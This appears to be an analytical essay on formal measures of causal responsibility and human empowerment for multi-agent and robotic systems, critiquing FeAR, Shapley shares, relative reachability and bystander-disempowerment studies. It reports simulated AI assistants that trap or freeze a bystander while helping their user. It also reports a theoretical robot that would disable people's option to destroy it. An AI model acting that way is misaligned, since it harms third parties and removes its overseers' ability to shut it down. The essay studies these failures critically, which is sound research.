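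Baier, Funke and Majumdar, in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, object that "Billy's rock missed" is not something anyone chose to do. If two assassins shoot someone without knowing of each other, we would hold both responsible, whichever bullet hits first. This is persuasive about moral responsibility, but it still makes sense to ask which bullet caused the victim's death.

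No definition of actual causation is accepted by everyone. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers 2021) mentions dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's account, and works through twelve formal definitions. Halpern admits that he knows no convincing way to show that a definition is the right one, so he aims only to show that his is useful.

### Degrees of responsibility

An event either is an actual cause or is not, so a vote for the winner counts as a cause equally in a landslide and in a close election. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern propose measuring a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on it. An event that is not a cause has degree zero.

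If a candidate wins 11–0, five voters must switch sides before any remaining supporter's vote is decisive, so each of the eleven has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, every supporter's vote is already decisive. No one has to switch first, so each of the six has a degree of 1.

These degrees add up to 6 in the close election and 11/6 in the landslide, so they aren't shares. If we divide responsibility by the Shapley value instead, each supporter gets 1/6 in the close election and 1/11 in the landslide. As Baier and colleagues point out, the degree of responsibility is meant for comparisons between situations, while the Shapley value is for comparing people within one. The degree is probably the right measure of how much a vote mattered, but dividing a fine requires shares.

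The number k also counts the changes needed, regardless of their size. A later review, *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), has an example in which one voter controls eight votes. That voter has a degree of responsibility of 1. Another voter has a degree of 1/2, because the second voter would become decisive if the first made just one change and split the eight votes evenly.

We can apply the degree of responsibility to options by treating the loss of each movement as an outcome. If A blocks two movements and B blocks one of the same two, A has a degree of 1 for the movement it blocks alone, and each has a degree of 1/2 for the movement they both block. Adding up each actor's degrees and dividing by the five movements gives 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B, the same as the Shapley division of movements. The results match because either actor alone is enough to block the shared movement. If blocking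 it took both of them, each would have a degree of 1 but a Shapley share of 1/2.

The degree of responsibility does not depend on what agents knew. Chockler and Halpern use a separate measure for that, the degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected before acting. Suppose only one rifle in a firing squad of ten has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks all ten rifles are equally likely to have the live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

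### Having been able to guarantee a better outcome

Another approach starts from the principle that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses an interpretation common in computer science, that an agent could have done otherwise if it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the other agents did.

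They illustrate this with two factories that can each dump a pollutant into a river, where 15 kg is enough to kill the fish. Suppose both dump all they have. The table compares this definition with the earlier ones, giving factory A's result first and B's second. The Shapley shares divide responsibility for the fish's death according to which groups could have prevented it by holding back.

| Stock of A and B | But-for cause | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share | Had a strategy that guaranteed survival |
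|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kg and 10 kg | yes, no | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | yes, no |
| 10 kg and 10 kg | yes, yes | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | yes, yes |
| 20 kg and 20 kg | no, no | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | no, no |

The last row has the same structure as the case of the two vans. Either factory could kill the fish alone, so neither could have guaranteed their survival. Jiang and Naumov call this a responsibility gap because the fish die and neither factory is individually responsible. The Shapley shares are the same in the last two rows, although in the second-to-last row either factory could have saved the fish.

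The strategic definition leaves a larger gap in responsibility than the but-for test does. Suppose both factories have 20 kg and decide at the same time, but only A dumps. A is the but-for cause of the fish dying. But A could not guarantee their survival by holding back, because B might have dumped too. So A is not responsible on this definition, even though B did nothing. That is hard to accept as an account of responsibility for what happened, though the definition may suit questions about who had the power to prevent it. FeAR avoids this result by treating the other agents' actual actions as fixed.

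### Deciding in turn

The gap narrows if the factories decide in turn. If B knows that A has held back, B can guarantee that the fish survive, so B is responsible if it then dumps. But if A dumps, nothing B does can save the fish, and A could not guarantee their survival when it chose, so nobody is responsible. Jiang and Naumov compare this ordering of decisions with "give way" signs and the rule of priority to the right, which determine which driver must decide first.

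For the gap that remains, Jiang and Naumov propose second-order responsibility, which is responsibility for the fact that nobody is responsible. By holding back, A could have ensured that B would be accountable if the fish died. With three factories that each have 20 kg and act in the sequence A, B, C, there can be a gap even at the second order, and A then has third-order responsibility for it. Jiang and Naumov prove that if n agents each act once in a fixed sequence, someone is responsible at order n or lower. Checking whether a given order is high enough to close every gap gets harder as the order rises.

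The alternative is to hold a group responsible, as George and colleagues do. If A holds back and then B and C both dump, B and C form the smallest group that could have saved the fish. Jiang and Naumov worry that B and C will blame each other, and prefer second-order responsibility because it singles out B. That worry is reasonable, but it is also reasonable to hold both responsible, since C also dumped enough to kill the fish and it seems wrong to excuse C just because B went first.

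Having agents decide in turn doesn't always prevent a responsibility gap. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes a prisoner on death row who can be spared only if both a clemency board and the governor agree. If the board refuses, the governor can't overrule it. But the board couldn't have guaranteed the prisoner's life either, since the governor might have refused. The same gap remains if the governor decides first.

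Their article also describes an uncle who braked at a yellow light and was hit by a lorry that could not have stopped in time. Under their definition, the uncle is responsible because driving on would have guaranteed no collision, while the lorry driver had no such option. In FeAR, the uncle scores zero if braking at the light is the baseline action. Neither method accounts for whether the lorry was following too closely if it is applied only from the moment the light changes.

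Changing who controls what can also close a gap. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) place three factories between three lakes. Each factory must dump its pollutant into one of two lakes, and the fish die in any lake that receives two loads. If the factories choose simultaneously, none can guarantee that all the fish survive, so nobody is ever responsible. If they choose in turn and one company controls the last two, that company can always send the loads to three different lakes, which closes the gap. Putting the first two factories under one company doesn't close it.

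Mohsen and Naumov also require at least k responsible agents for every harmful outcome, so that agents can check each other. They prove that if some division of control achieves this, some division among just k agents does too. Jiang and Naumov, by contrast, treat having more than one responsible agent as a defect, which they call diffusion. Each view seems right for a different purpose. Having several people who could each prevent a disaster makes it less likely, but also makes it harder to single out one of them as responsible afterwards.

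### When outcomes are uncertain

The effect of an action can depend on chance, as when a driver brakes on ice, though it doesn't in any of these examples. *On Quantitative Analysis of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems* (Mu and Oren, 2026) compares ways of measuring responsibility from the possible courses of events. One measure takes the proportion of courses with the relevant outcome, another weights them by probability, and a third uses entropy, here the rate at which the number of such courses grows with their length. The measures gave different results in a repeated game where two players each cooperate or defect. An analyst therefore has to choose a measure even after settling which kind of responsibility to assess.

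*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses Shapley shares instead. Two automated cars approach an icy junction from different directions and will crash unless at least one stops. Braking fails to stop car 1 with probability 0.2 and car 2 with probability 0.6. Suppose neither brakes, so they are certain to crash.

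To work out the shares, Mu and Najib keep some of the cars' actual choices and let the other cars do whatever makes a crash least likely:

- If both cars may choose again, both brake, and the probability of a crash is 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12.
- If only car 1 keeps its choice, car 2 brakes, and the probability is 0.6.
- If only car 2 keeps its choice, car 1 brakes, and the probability is 0.2.
- If both keep their choices, the probability is 1.

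Car 1's choice adds 0.48 to the probability if car 2 brakes and 0.8 if it doesn't, so its share is the average, 0.64. Car 2's choice adds 0.08 or 0.4, depending on what car 1 does, so its share is 0.24. The shares add up to 0.88 because no choice the cars had left could have avoided the remaining 0.12.

This method compares each agent's action with the safest one available, not with what a norm requires. A car with right of way would get a share of responsibility for failing to brake, whereas in FeAR it would score zero if driving on were its baseline action. Car 1 gets the larger share because its brakes were more likely to work. Mu and Najib regard this as a virtue, since car 1 was better able to prevent the crash. This result is less attractive if car 2 slid because its owner had put off replacing worn tyres. The calculation takes the tyres as given, so the owner's neglect reduces car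 2's share.

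## Loss of control over the future: empowerment and bystanders

Suppose Ben locks the door of a small room while Ana is reading in the middle of it. For the next second or so she can make the same movements as before, so Ben's FeAR score over a short window is zero. If he books the only meeting room for the afternoon, nobody loses a movement at the time, but a colleague can't get in at three o'clock. A longer window would help only a little, because each agent in FeAR continues a single action throughout the window, and leaving a building usually takes several different actions.

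To see when the lock starts to matter, suppose Ana's room is a three-by-three grid of cells with thin walls, a door in the middle of one wall and open ground outside. She starts in the centre, and at each step she can stay or move one cell up, down, left or right.

| Steps | Places she can reach, door open | Places she can reach, door locked | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 0.15 |
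| 3 | 13 | 9 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 18 | 9 | 1 |

The last column gives her loss of empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can determine its future states. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment* that an agent in a locked room scores the same over a single step as one in an open field.

### Control as information

Empowerment treats an agent's actions as messages and its later states as the signal received. The more someone can work out about what Ana did from seeing only where she ended up, the more her actions affected the outcome; if they can work out nothing, her actions made no difference.

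The calculation starts with entropy, which measures uncertainty. If S is the later state and p(s) is the probability of each possible state, the entropy is H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s), in bits. Two equally likely states give 1 bit, and four give 2 bits. Let H(S|A) be the uncertainty about the state that remains once the action A is known. Mutual information is the difference:

I(A;S) = H(S) − H(S|A)

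Its value depends on how often the agent chooses each action. Empowerment is the largest value that any way of choosing could produce, which engineers call the channel capacity from A to S:

E = max I(A;S), over all probability distributions for A

For several steps, A stands for a whole sequence of actions and S for the state at the end.

Suppose Ana has four actions with four distinct results. If she picks each a quarter of the time, H(S) is 2 bits. H(S|A) is zero because each action has only one result, so her empowerment is 2 bits. Another agent then leaves a box in a corridor, so two of her actions now end in the same place. With three distinct results left, her empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. She reaches that maximum by making the three results equally likely, which means choosing each of the two merged actions a sixth of the time. If she kept choosing all four actions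 equally often, the mutual information would be only 1.5 bits.

When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can bring about. Halving that number reduces empowerment by 1 bit, whether the number falls from eighteen to nine or from two to one. Like FeAR, empowerment then depends only on how many states the agent can bring about, not on which ones.

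Empowerment counts only states the agent can tell apart. Salge and colleagues describe a grid world in which an agent can push a box. If the agent can sense where the box is, its empowerment is higher near the box. If it can't, the box has no effect on its empowerment. A bystander could therefore lose empowerment by losing information. If Ben covers the signs in a hospital, a visitor can still walk anywhere but may no longer know which ward she has reached.

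The number of steps, or horizon, is also a choice, and a longer horizon isn't always better. When an agent can get from any place to any other within the horizon, all positions have the same empowerment. If Ben blocks a corridor and the detour adds ten steps, Ana loses some empowerment over five steps but perhaps none over fifty, even though she still has to take the detour.

### Reaching a state and having a say in it

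Counting reachable states is simpler than computing empowerment, and it gives the same ranking when each action has only one possible result. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained simulated helpers to maximize the choice of another agent, called the leader, without knowing its goals. The leader's *discrete choice* is the number of states it can reach with positive probability after a given number of steps, and its *entropic choice* is the entropy of the distribution over those states.

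Both can stay the same while the leader loses control. Suppose Ana can ask for any of four meeting rooms:

| How the office assigns rooms | Reachable rooms | Entropic choice, if she asks for each equally often | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| She gets the room she asks for | 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| She gets it 70% of the time, and otherwise one of the others at random | 4 | 2 bits | 0.64 bits |
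| The office ignores her request and draws lots | 4 | 2 bits | 0 |

In the bottom row, Ana may end up in any of the rooms, but her request doesn't affect which one. Entropic choice measures only H(S), so it includes variety that comes from chance or other people. Empowerment subtracts H(S|A), the part of that variety that her actions don't explain.

Relative reachability comes from the same DeepMind work on side effects that compared inaction baselines. It also depends on which states an agent can reach, but compares each one with a baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define R(x;s) as how easily an agent that starts in state x can reach state s if it does its best. The value is 1 if the agent is already there and falls as the number of steps grows, unless one leaves out the discount for delay. For a current state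 x and a baseline state b, the penalty is the average loss over all states:

d(x;b) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(b;s) − R(x;s), 0)

Here |S| is the number of states. Since the maximum removes negative terms, gains in some states can't cancel losses in others, which is an advantage over both FeAR and empowerment. If ten states matter and an action closes three and opens three, the penalty without the discount is 0.3, while a plain count would show no change.

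It doesn't solve the problem with the rooms, though. If the office draws lots every day and Ana can keep asking, she will eventually get each room. Without the discount, all four rooms remain fully reachable and the penalty is zero. With the discount, the penalty reflects the delay, but it would be the same if a long walk caused that delay.

Relative reachability also measures what the robot can reach. If a robot locks Ana's door and keeps the key, it can undo the change at any time, so the undiscounted penalty is zero even though Ana is locked in. Measuring her loss would require calculating R using her actions and treating the robot's behaviour as part of her environment.

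Even a helper that tries to increase the right person's options can restrict them. In one of the grid worlds in which Franzmeyer and colleagues tested their method, the leader wanted an apple at the end of a dead-end hallway. A helper that gave weight to long-term choice stayed out of the way if it looked many steps ahead. If it looked only a few steps ahead, it stood in the entrance and kept the leader out, because a dead end offers few options. In a different grid world, helpers with longer horizons learned to stand on a switch that held a door open for the leader.

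### When helping one person costs another

All of these helpers had one person to help. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, added a second person. (They posted the paper in November 2025 and later retitled it *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*.) An AI assistant serves a *user*, and a *bystander* acts in the same space, but the assistant isn't there to help the bystander. In a hospital, for example, the user might be a nurse and the bystander a patient. The assistant doesn't know what either of them wants, and it is rewarded for increasing the user's empowerment.

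Their definition of disempowerment compares two policies, or rules for choosing actions. Let J(π) be the bystander's expected empowerment when the assistant follows policy π, added up over a run with later steps counting for less. Let ρ be a reference policy. Then:

D = J(ρ) − J(π)

The assistant disempowers the bystander if D is positive. This is again a counterfactual test, but it replaces the assistant's whole policy instead of one action. The user and the bystander keep their own policies and can still respond to what happens, whereas FeAR would hold their movements fixed. For example, a bystander who finds a hallway blocked may look for another way.

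Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when D must be positive. Call an action a trade-off action if, compared with the reference policy, it raises the user's empowerment by at least δᵤ and lowers the bystander's by at least δ. The theorem has two conditions:

- The trained assistant chooses trade-off actions more often than the reference assistant would in the same states. The total excess, weighted by how often the trained assistant visits each state, is at least η.
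- Everything else that differs between the two assistants gives the bystander back at most ε.

Then D ≥ ηδ − ε, so the assistant disempowers the bystander whenever ηδ > ε.

For example, suppose the assistant passes the same hallway four times (ignoring the discount for later steps). The reference assistant would close it on 10% of visits and the trained one on 60%, so η is 4 × 0.5 = 2. If the bystander loses at least 0.8 bits per closing, the loss from the extra closings is at least 1.6 bits. If the trained assistant's other behaviour restores at most 1 bit, D is at least 0.6 bits.

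The theorem is little more than arithmetic. If the harm from some actions is greater than everything that offsets it, there is harm overall. The theorem assumes, rather than proves, that an assistant trained to help one person will choose trade-off actions. The user's gain, δᵤ, doesn't appear in the bound and only explains why such an assistant would have an incentive to choose them.

The proof also counts some losses more than once. Each δ already covers the bystander's loss over the rest of the run, but the theorem adds another δ for every later step at which the assistant picks a trade-off action. If an assistant holds a hallway shut for ten steps, the loss at the tenth step can be counted ten times. The allowance ε has to cover the excess, so it may have to be much larger than any real benefit to the bystander.

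Yang and colleagues then apply the theorem to bottlenecks, such as a hallway that the assistant can close. They define a closure as an action that leaves the bystander a strictly smaller set of reachable states than some action that keeps the hallway open, with a loss of at least δ. This fits the intuition well, but it measures the loss against one particular alternative, whereas the theorem's proof measures it against what the reference assistant does on average. If the reference assistant usually closes the hallway too, closing it needn't be a trade-off action in the sense used in the proof.

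### The Disempower-Grid experiments

Most of the evidence comes from simulations in Disempower-Grid, a set of grid worlds that Yang and colleagues built for this purpose. The "humans" are programs that plan a route to a goal and follow it. Each earns a reward for reaching its own goal, and both can stand on the same goal square, so they aren't competing for it. They can't walk through each other, walls or the movable boxes.

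Four hand-designed grids differ in what the assistant can do:

- **Push/Pull Adjacent:** the assistant moves around the grid and can push or pull boxes next to it.
- **Push Adjacent:** it can push boxes but not pull them, so it may not be able to undo a move.
- **Move Any:** it has no body and can move any box to a neighbouring free cell.
- **Move Any and Freeze:** it can also freeze the bystander for four time steps.

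The assistant disempowered the bystander in all four grids. In the first, it pushed a box into a hallway, which gave the user more room but shut the bystander in. The user would have gained just as much if the assistant had stepped aside without touching the box, and the assistant could have pulled the box back afterwards but never did. I think this is the study's most informative result, because the two people's interests didn't really conflict. The assistant's reward didn't include the bystander, so it had no reason to prefer the harmless way of helping.

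The assistant that could only push helped the user less than the one that could also pull, but it harmed the bystander about as much, so limiting what an assistant can do doesn't necessarily limit the harm. In the last grid, rewarding the assistant only for the user's empowerment led it to freeze the bystander, and it did so more often as training went on. This is probably because a bystander who can't move doesn't interfere with where the user ends up.

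The results held when the researchers trained assistants to maximize discrete choice, entropic choice or the variance of the user's final positions instead of empowerment. All of these assistants disempowered the bystander in all four grids. The bystander's reward, which doesn't depend on how one estimates empowerment, also fell in the hallway grid.

To check whether the goals mattered, Yang and colleagues moved the key and the goals around the first grid in 110 ways. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them (96%). In the other four, the goal was in the hallway and the assistant couldn't push the box there. This is good evidence that the harm doesn't come from conflicting goals, but weaker evidence of how common the harm is, because the walls, boxes and starting positions never changed.

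The layouts also favour this result. In the hand-designed grids, the researchers trapped the user in a corner at the start to make the contrast between the two people as strong as possible, though they add that disempowerment can occur without this. Their procedure for generating new layouts similarly starts the user in a cell with few open neighbours and puts boxes beside it. It places the remaining boxes away from the bystander's shortest path and discards any layout in which the bystander can't reach its goal. The user therefore has a lot to gain from moved boxes, while the bystander starts with a clear route and has a lot to lose. The researchers say that disempowerment requires a bottleneck and doesn't occur in every layout. The 96% figure comes from one layout of this kind, and the experiments don't show how many homes or hospitals resemble it.

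### Which quantity the experiments measured

The definition of disempowerment uses *effective* empowerment, which is the mutual information under the agent's actual policy rather than the maximum over all policies. The two measures differ greatly for people with habits. Suppose Ana can leave a building by four doors but always uses the north one. Her empowerment is 2 bits, but her effective empowerment is zero because seeing which door she used gives an observer no new information.

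If Ben now bricks up the other three doors, her empowerment falls from 2 bits to zero. Her effective empowerment was already zero, so by that measure she has lost nothing. If he instead blocks the north door and she starts to alternate between east and west, her effective empowerment rises to 1 bit, so the obstruction would count as a benefit.

The simulated people in Disempower-Grid also behave predictably. Once its goal is fixed, a route planner makes practically the same choice every time it is in the same situation. Its true effective empowerment would be close to zero whatever the assistant did, so the assistant could hardly reduce it.

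The experiments avoid this because they don't calculate effective empowerment. The assistant doesn't know the user's policy, so Yang and colleagues assume that people act at random. They sample some of the possible action sequences, a method taken from *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014). They describe the result as a lower bound on true effective empowerment. That can't be right for someone who always acts the same way, because that person's true effective empowerment is zero. Random choice does give a lower bound on ordinary empowerment, since it is one of the policies over which the maximum is taken. In this case the estimate seems to be a better measure of lost options than effective empowerment itself.

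The published algorithm has a stranger feature. It tries each possible first action many times, lets everyone move at random for the remaining steps, and calculates how much the person's final position reveals about that first action. The person's later moves count as noise, although they are part of her control over where she goes. Take someone on a long, empty path who can step only left or right:

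| Steps | Empowerment | Estimate from the first action alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 2 | 1.58 bits | 0.5 bits |
| 3 | 2 bits | 0.31 bits |

Her control grows with each step, but the estimate shrinks because later random moves hide the effect of her first move. The estimate is still zero for someone who is completely boxed in, and it is probably reasonable to use it to compare two positions over the same number of steps. But the size of a loss in these units means little, and the estimate works badly over long horizons, where locked doors and booked rooms matter most.

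The algorithm also makes the assistant move at random while it calculates the bystander's empowerment, so the assistant's real behaviour affects the result only through the situation it has already created. Suppose an assistant would shut a door whenever the bystander came near. The definition takes the assistant's policy into account, so the bystander's empowerment is lower from the start, but the estimate treats the door as open until the assistant shuts it. The estimate also gives no credit in advance to an assistant that reliably opens the door for the bystander. FeAR misses successful threats for a similar reason.

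### A random assistant as the standard

D also depends on the reference policy, which in the experiments was an assistant that acts at random. That is a sensible control for the researchers' question of whether training an assistant to empower one person makes another worse off. It is much less suitable for deciding whether the assistant, or whoever deployed it, is responsible for a restriction.

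Suppose the bystander starts out boxed in, with zero bits of empowerment. An assistant moving boxes at random frees the bystander in a quarter of runs, and being free is worth 2 bits, so the bystander's average empowerment under this reference is 0.5 bits. A trained assistant that works in another room leaves the bystander at zero. By the definition, it has disempowered the bystander by 0.5 bits, although it did nothing to the bystander and nobody had asked it to help. If it should have helped, that is because it had a duty to help, and comparing it with a random assistant can't establish whether it had one.

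The opposite error is also possible. An assistant that can freeze people and acts at random will often freeze the bystander. Suppose this leaves the bystander with 0.8 bits of empowerment on average, while a trained assistant that freezes the bystander less often leaves 1 bit and one that stands still leaves 2. Compared with the random assistant, the trained one counts as having empowered the bystander by 0.2 bits, even though the bystander would have had twice as much empowerment if the trained assistant had done nothing.

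A random reference also changes with the list of actions. If the assistant gains a second way to freeze people, random behaviour becomes more harmful, which makes every other policy look better. Two assistants with different abilities therefore face different standards, even if they behave identically.

The hallway result probably doesn't depend on this choice. The bystander's way out was open at the start, and Yang and colleagues report that the bystander did better than the user with either a random assistant or one that did nothing. The definition also allows any reference policy. For questions of responsibility, a better policy would be the behavior people may expect of an assistant in that place, such as leaving hallways clear. That policy would resemble the Delft group's baseline action and raise the same dispute about who sets the norm.

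### Protecting several people at once

Yang and colleagues tested the obvious remedy, rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment, in the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. The remedy worked better than they had expected, but the user's reward fell significantly while the bystander's rose. The method also requires the assistant to know what each bystander is able to do, which is hard in a busy hospital.

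Maximizing the sum of people's empowerment doesn't protect any particular person. If one plan leaves the user with 5 bits and the bystander with none, and another leaves each with 2, the sum favours the first. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) develops from axioms an objective that gives more weight to whoever has least. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) derives algorithms for computing a measure of this kind.

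They start from goals instead of channel capacity. For each goal a person might have, let C be the probability that she would attain it if she pursued it, reduced for delay. Her individual power is:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ, summed over all her possible goals

The exponent ζ is greater than 1 (they suggest 2), so a few reliable goals count for more than many doubtful ones. If she can attain any one of k different goals with certainty, and no others, her power is log₂ k, the same as her empowerment in the deterministic case.

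This measure handles habits better than effective empowerment does. Ana always uses the north door, but the measure depends on what she would do if she wanted to leave by another one. It also allows for people making mistakes, which channel capacity ignores. For a person who picks the intended option from a menu of k with some chance of error, Heitzig and Potham find that the best menu has about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β measures how reliably she chooses. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, that is about six. A robot that maximized channel capacity would keep adding more. However, the measure relies on a model of how people behave when they have a given goal, so an assistant with a bad model could wrongly conclude that it was empowering people.

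To combine people, they use:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over everyone

A larger ξ means more aversion to inequality. With ξ = 1, the plan that leaves one agent 5 bits and the other 0 gives P = −0.04, and the plan that leaves each agent 2 bits gives P = 1, so this objective ranks the second plan higher, unlike the sum.

Heitzig and Potham prove that no increase in power for k other people with 1 bit each can make up for reducing one person from 1 bit to 0, as long as k ≤ 2^ξ − 1. If ξ is 3, no increase for seven others is enough, but a large enough increase for eight would be. They describe this as protecting a person's last bit of choice, but the same limit applies to a drop from 5 bits to 4 if everyone starts at 5. The last bit gets special protection only when others have more. For example, if ξ is 1 and the others have 4 bits each, at least nine of them must gain power to outweigh one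 person's fall from 1 bit to 0.

This protection is strong, but it has drawbacks. The objective treats everyone alike, so the person who bought the assistant has no special claim on it. In one of the two researchers' worked models, a robot with this objective would usually let people pause it but would take away their option to destroy it by disabling the button, because losing its help would permanently leave them with less power. These results come from small theoretical models, and the researchers themselves call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach.

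P also measures how much power people have, not who changed it. Suppose two assistants, each serving its own user, push boxes into the same hallway and shut in the same bystander. P falls, but replacing either assistant's policy alone would leave the hallway blocked, so neither disempowers the bystander by the definition above, as in the case of the two vans. One could replace both policies with their reference policies at once, as group FeAR does for single actions, but the Disempower-Grid experiments include only one assistant.

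## From restricting options to being responsible

The Delft group draws a conclusion about responsibility from a positive FeAR score. In 2023, George and colleagues started from the principle that an agent who restricts another's feasible actions bears responsibility for the other's "state and safety". In 2025, George and colleagues described it as causal responsibility for the other's trajectory, in proportion to the reduction. Step by step, the argument goes like this:

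1. The actor left the affected agent fewer options than its baseline action would have left.
2. Narrowing someone's options contributes causally to what they then do.
3. The actor is therefore causally responsible, at least in part, for the affected agent's trajectory.
4. Moral responsibility requires causal responsibility, but it also requires more.

Once someone has chosen a baseline and decided what counts as an option, step 1 only requires counting. Most of the argument depends on step 2, which George and colleagues offer as an intuition, illustrated by the robot that makes a pedestrian slow down. Step 2 clearly holds in that case, but not in general.

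### Losing options without changing course

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), John Locke describes a man who is carried, fast asleep, into a room with someone he longs to talk to, and locked in. The man wakes up, is delighted with the company and stays willingly. Locke used the case to show that a person can do something voluntarily without being free to do otherwise. The case also shows that restricting someone's options is different from causally contributing to what they do. Whoever locked the door took away every way of leaving, but the man would have stayed even if it had been open.

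One could reply that the lock was a cause after all. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, use a test from legal theory called NESS, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, a condition is a cause of an outcome if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that together guarantee the outcome but would not guarantee it without that condition. The man's presence in the room earlier in the evening and the locked door together guarantee that he is still there at midnight. His earlier presence alone does not guarantee this, so the lock passes the test.

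This reply is weaker than it looks, because Braham and van Hees admit that the test can give the wrong result in similar cases. In their example, one assassin poisons a victim, and another had planned to shoot only if the first did not. The second assassin's plan guarantees the victim's death, so it passes the test, although he never fired. The lock is much like that plan, since it would have held the man back only if he had tried to leave.

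A weaker claim is more promising. The lock reduced the man's control over where he spent the evening, whether or not he wanted to use that control. This reading fits well with George and colleagues' description of the feasible action space as representing the agency available to an agent. But reducing someone's control over what he does is different from being causally responsible for what he does, and a count of options supports only the claim about control.

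Locke's man might have wanted to leave, but there are some options that nobody would take. Stanley Benn and W. L. Weinstein, whom Braham and van Hees discuss, thought that being able to cut off one's own ears doesn't affect how free a person is, because nobody in their senses would consider it. Carter disagrees, and such options may have some value, but removing one can hardly change what a person does.

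A robot can score higher than another while having less influence on where a pedestrian goes. Suppose she has ten safe movements and is certain to go straight on if she can. A robot that blocks three movements behind her scores 0.3 but doesn't change what she does. If a different robot blocks only the way ahead, it scores 0.1, and she has to do something else.

FeAR makes more sense when nobody knows what the pedestrian intends. If all ten movements are equally likely, as George and colleagues assume in their grid world, then 0.3 is the probability that the robot has blocked the movement she would have chosen. (If the robot also opens some movements, FeAR gives the net change instead.) On this reading, narrowing someone's options makes them more likely to have to change course. This version of step 2 is defensible, and it suits a robot that has to plan without knowing where people are going.

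After the event, we often have a good idea of what the pedestrian would have done, but to use that knowledge we need a model of how she chooses. FeAR needs no such model. George and colleagues count this as an advantage, and it is one, since models of behaviour can be wrong. But it also means that FeAR can't distinguish a restriction that changed someone's path from one that she never noticed.

### Changing course without losing options

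Suppose a man tells a driver that the bridge ahead is closed when it is open. She believes him and takes the long way round. Every road is as open to her as before, so his FeAR score is zero. A passenger who persuaded her, with good reasons, to take the scenic route would also score zero. Yet each of them contributed more to her route than a lorry that narrowed a lane along the way.

The liar's score of zero is a problem for step 4. George and colleagues argue that, because blame requires causal responsibility, FeAR can provide a quantitative starting point for judging other kinds of responsibility. If FeAR measured all of causal responsibility, a score of zero would clear an actor of blame. But it would then clear the liar, the driver whose threat keeps a cyclist waiting at a junction, and each of the two van drivers who trap a cyclist in a corner. So a score of zero doesn't show that someone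 contributed nothing to what happened, although a positive score may be evidence that they did contribute.

Negative scores raise another difficulty. When two simulated agents make room for each other, George and colleagues conclude that neither is causally responsible for the other's trajectory. But if a pedestrian crosses because a driver stopped, the driver contributed to her crossing, just as a guard who unlocks a cell contributes to an escape. They also claim that an agent without causal influence can't earn praise. Taken literally, these two claims imply that the driver deserves no thanks for stopping. The simplest fix is to treat the size of a score as the amount of influence on someone's options and its sign as the direction.

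### A trajectory is not an outcome

In the 2025 paper, a trajectory consists of an agent's position and velocity at every moment of the time window, and whether the agent is in a collision. An outcome is usually a single fact, such as a cyclist's broken arm. A person can be responsible for one but not the other.

Braham and van Hees make a similar distinction. If there were no women on the ballot, someone may be responsible for the election of Bob but not for the election of a man. Now suppose a fallen tree blocks a cyclist's way ahead and a driver blocks her way to the right, so she swerves left. The driver contributed to the cyclist going left, but not to her having to swerve.

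George and colleagues sometimes move from claims about trajectories to claims about outcomes without further argument. In their 2023 paper, they write that if a collision happened, the score indicates an agent's share of responsibility, though a positive score doesn't mean that one happened. Two hypothetical crashes show why the score doesn't necessarily indicate that share. In both, the cyclist would have had ten safe movements if the driver had waited.

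- The driver blocks one movement. The cyclist happens to choose that movement, and they collide. The driver scores 0.1, although she would have been fine if he had waited.
- The driver blocks nine movements. The cyclist, who is looking at her phone, rides into a wall that was there all along. The driver scores 0.9, although she would have hit the wall just the same if he had waited.

If the cyclist had been trying to avoid a crash, the driver in the second case might well bear some responsibility, because he left her very little room for error. Finding out whether she was trying requires looking at what she was doing, which FeAR deliberately ignores.

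### Dividing a collision between two cars

The 2025 paper comes closest to treating FeAR as a share of responsibility in its simulated collision between two agents, which George and colleagues also discuss as vehicles. In this scene, described earlier, car 1 speeds up behind car 2, which brakes lightly. For each car's collision, they compare the car's own self-term with the other car's FeAR.

| | Car 1's responsibility | Car 2's responsibility |
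|---|---|---|
| For the collision of car 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| For the collision of car 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

George and colleagues conclude that car 1 is more responsible than car 2 for car 1's collision, and that the two are equally responsible for car 2's collision. They suggest that such responsibility values could help divide the cost of damage to each vehicle. If each car needed €1,000 of repairs, car 1 would pay €1,300 in total and car 2 would pay €700.

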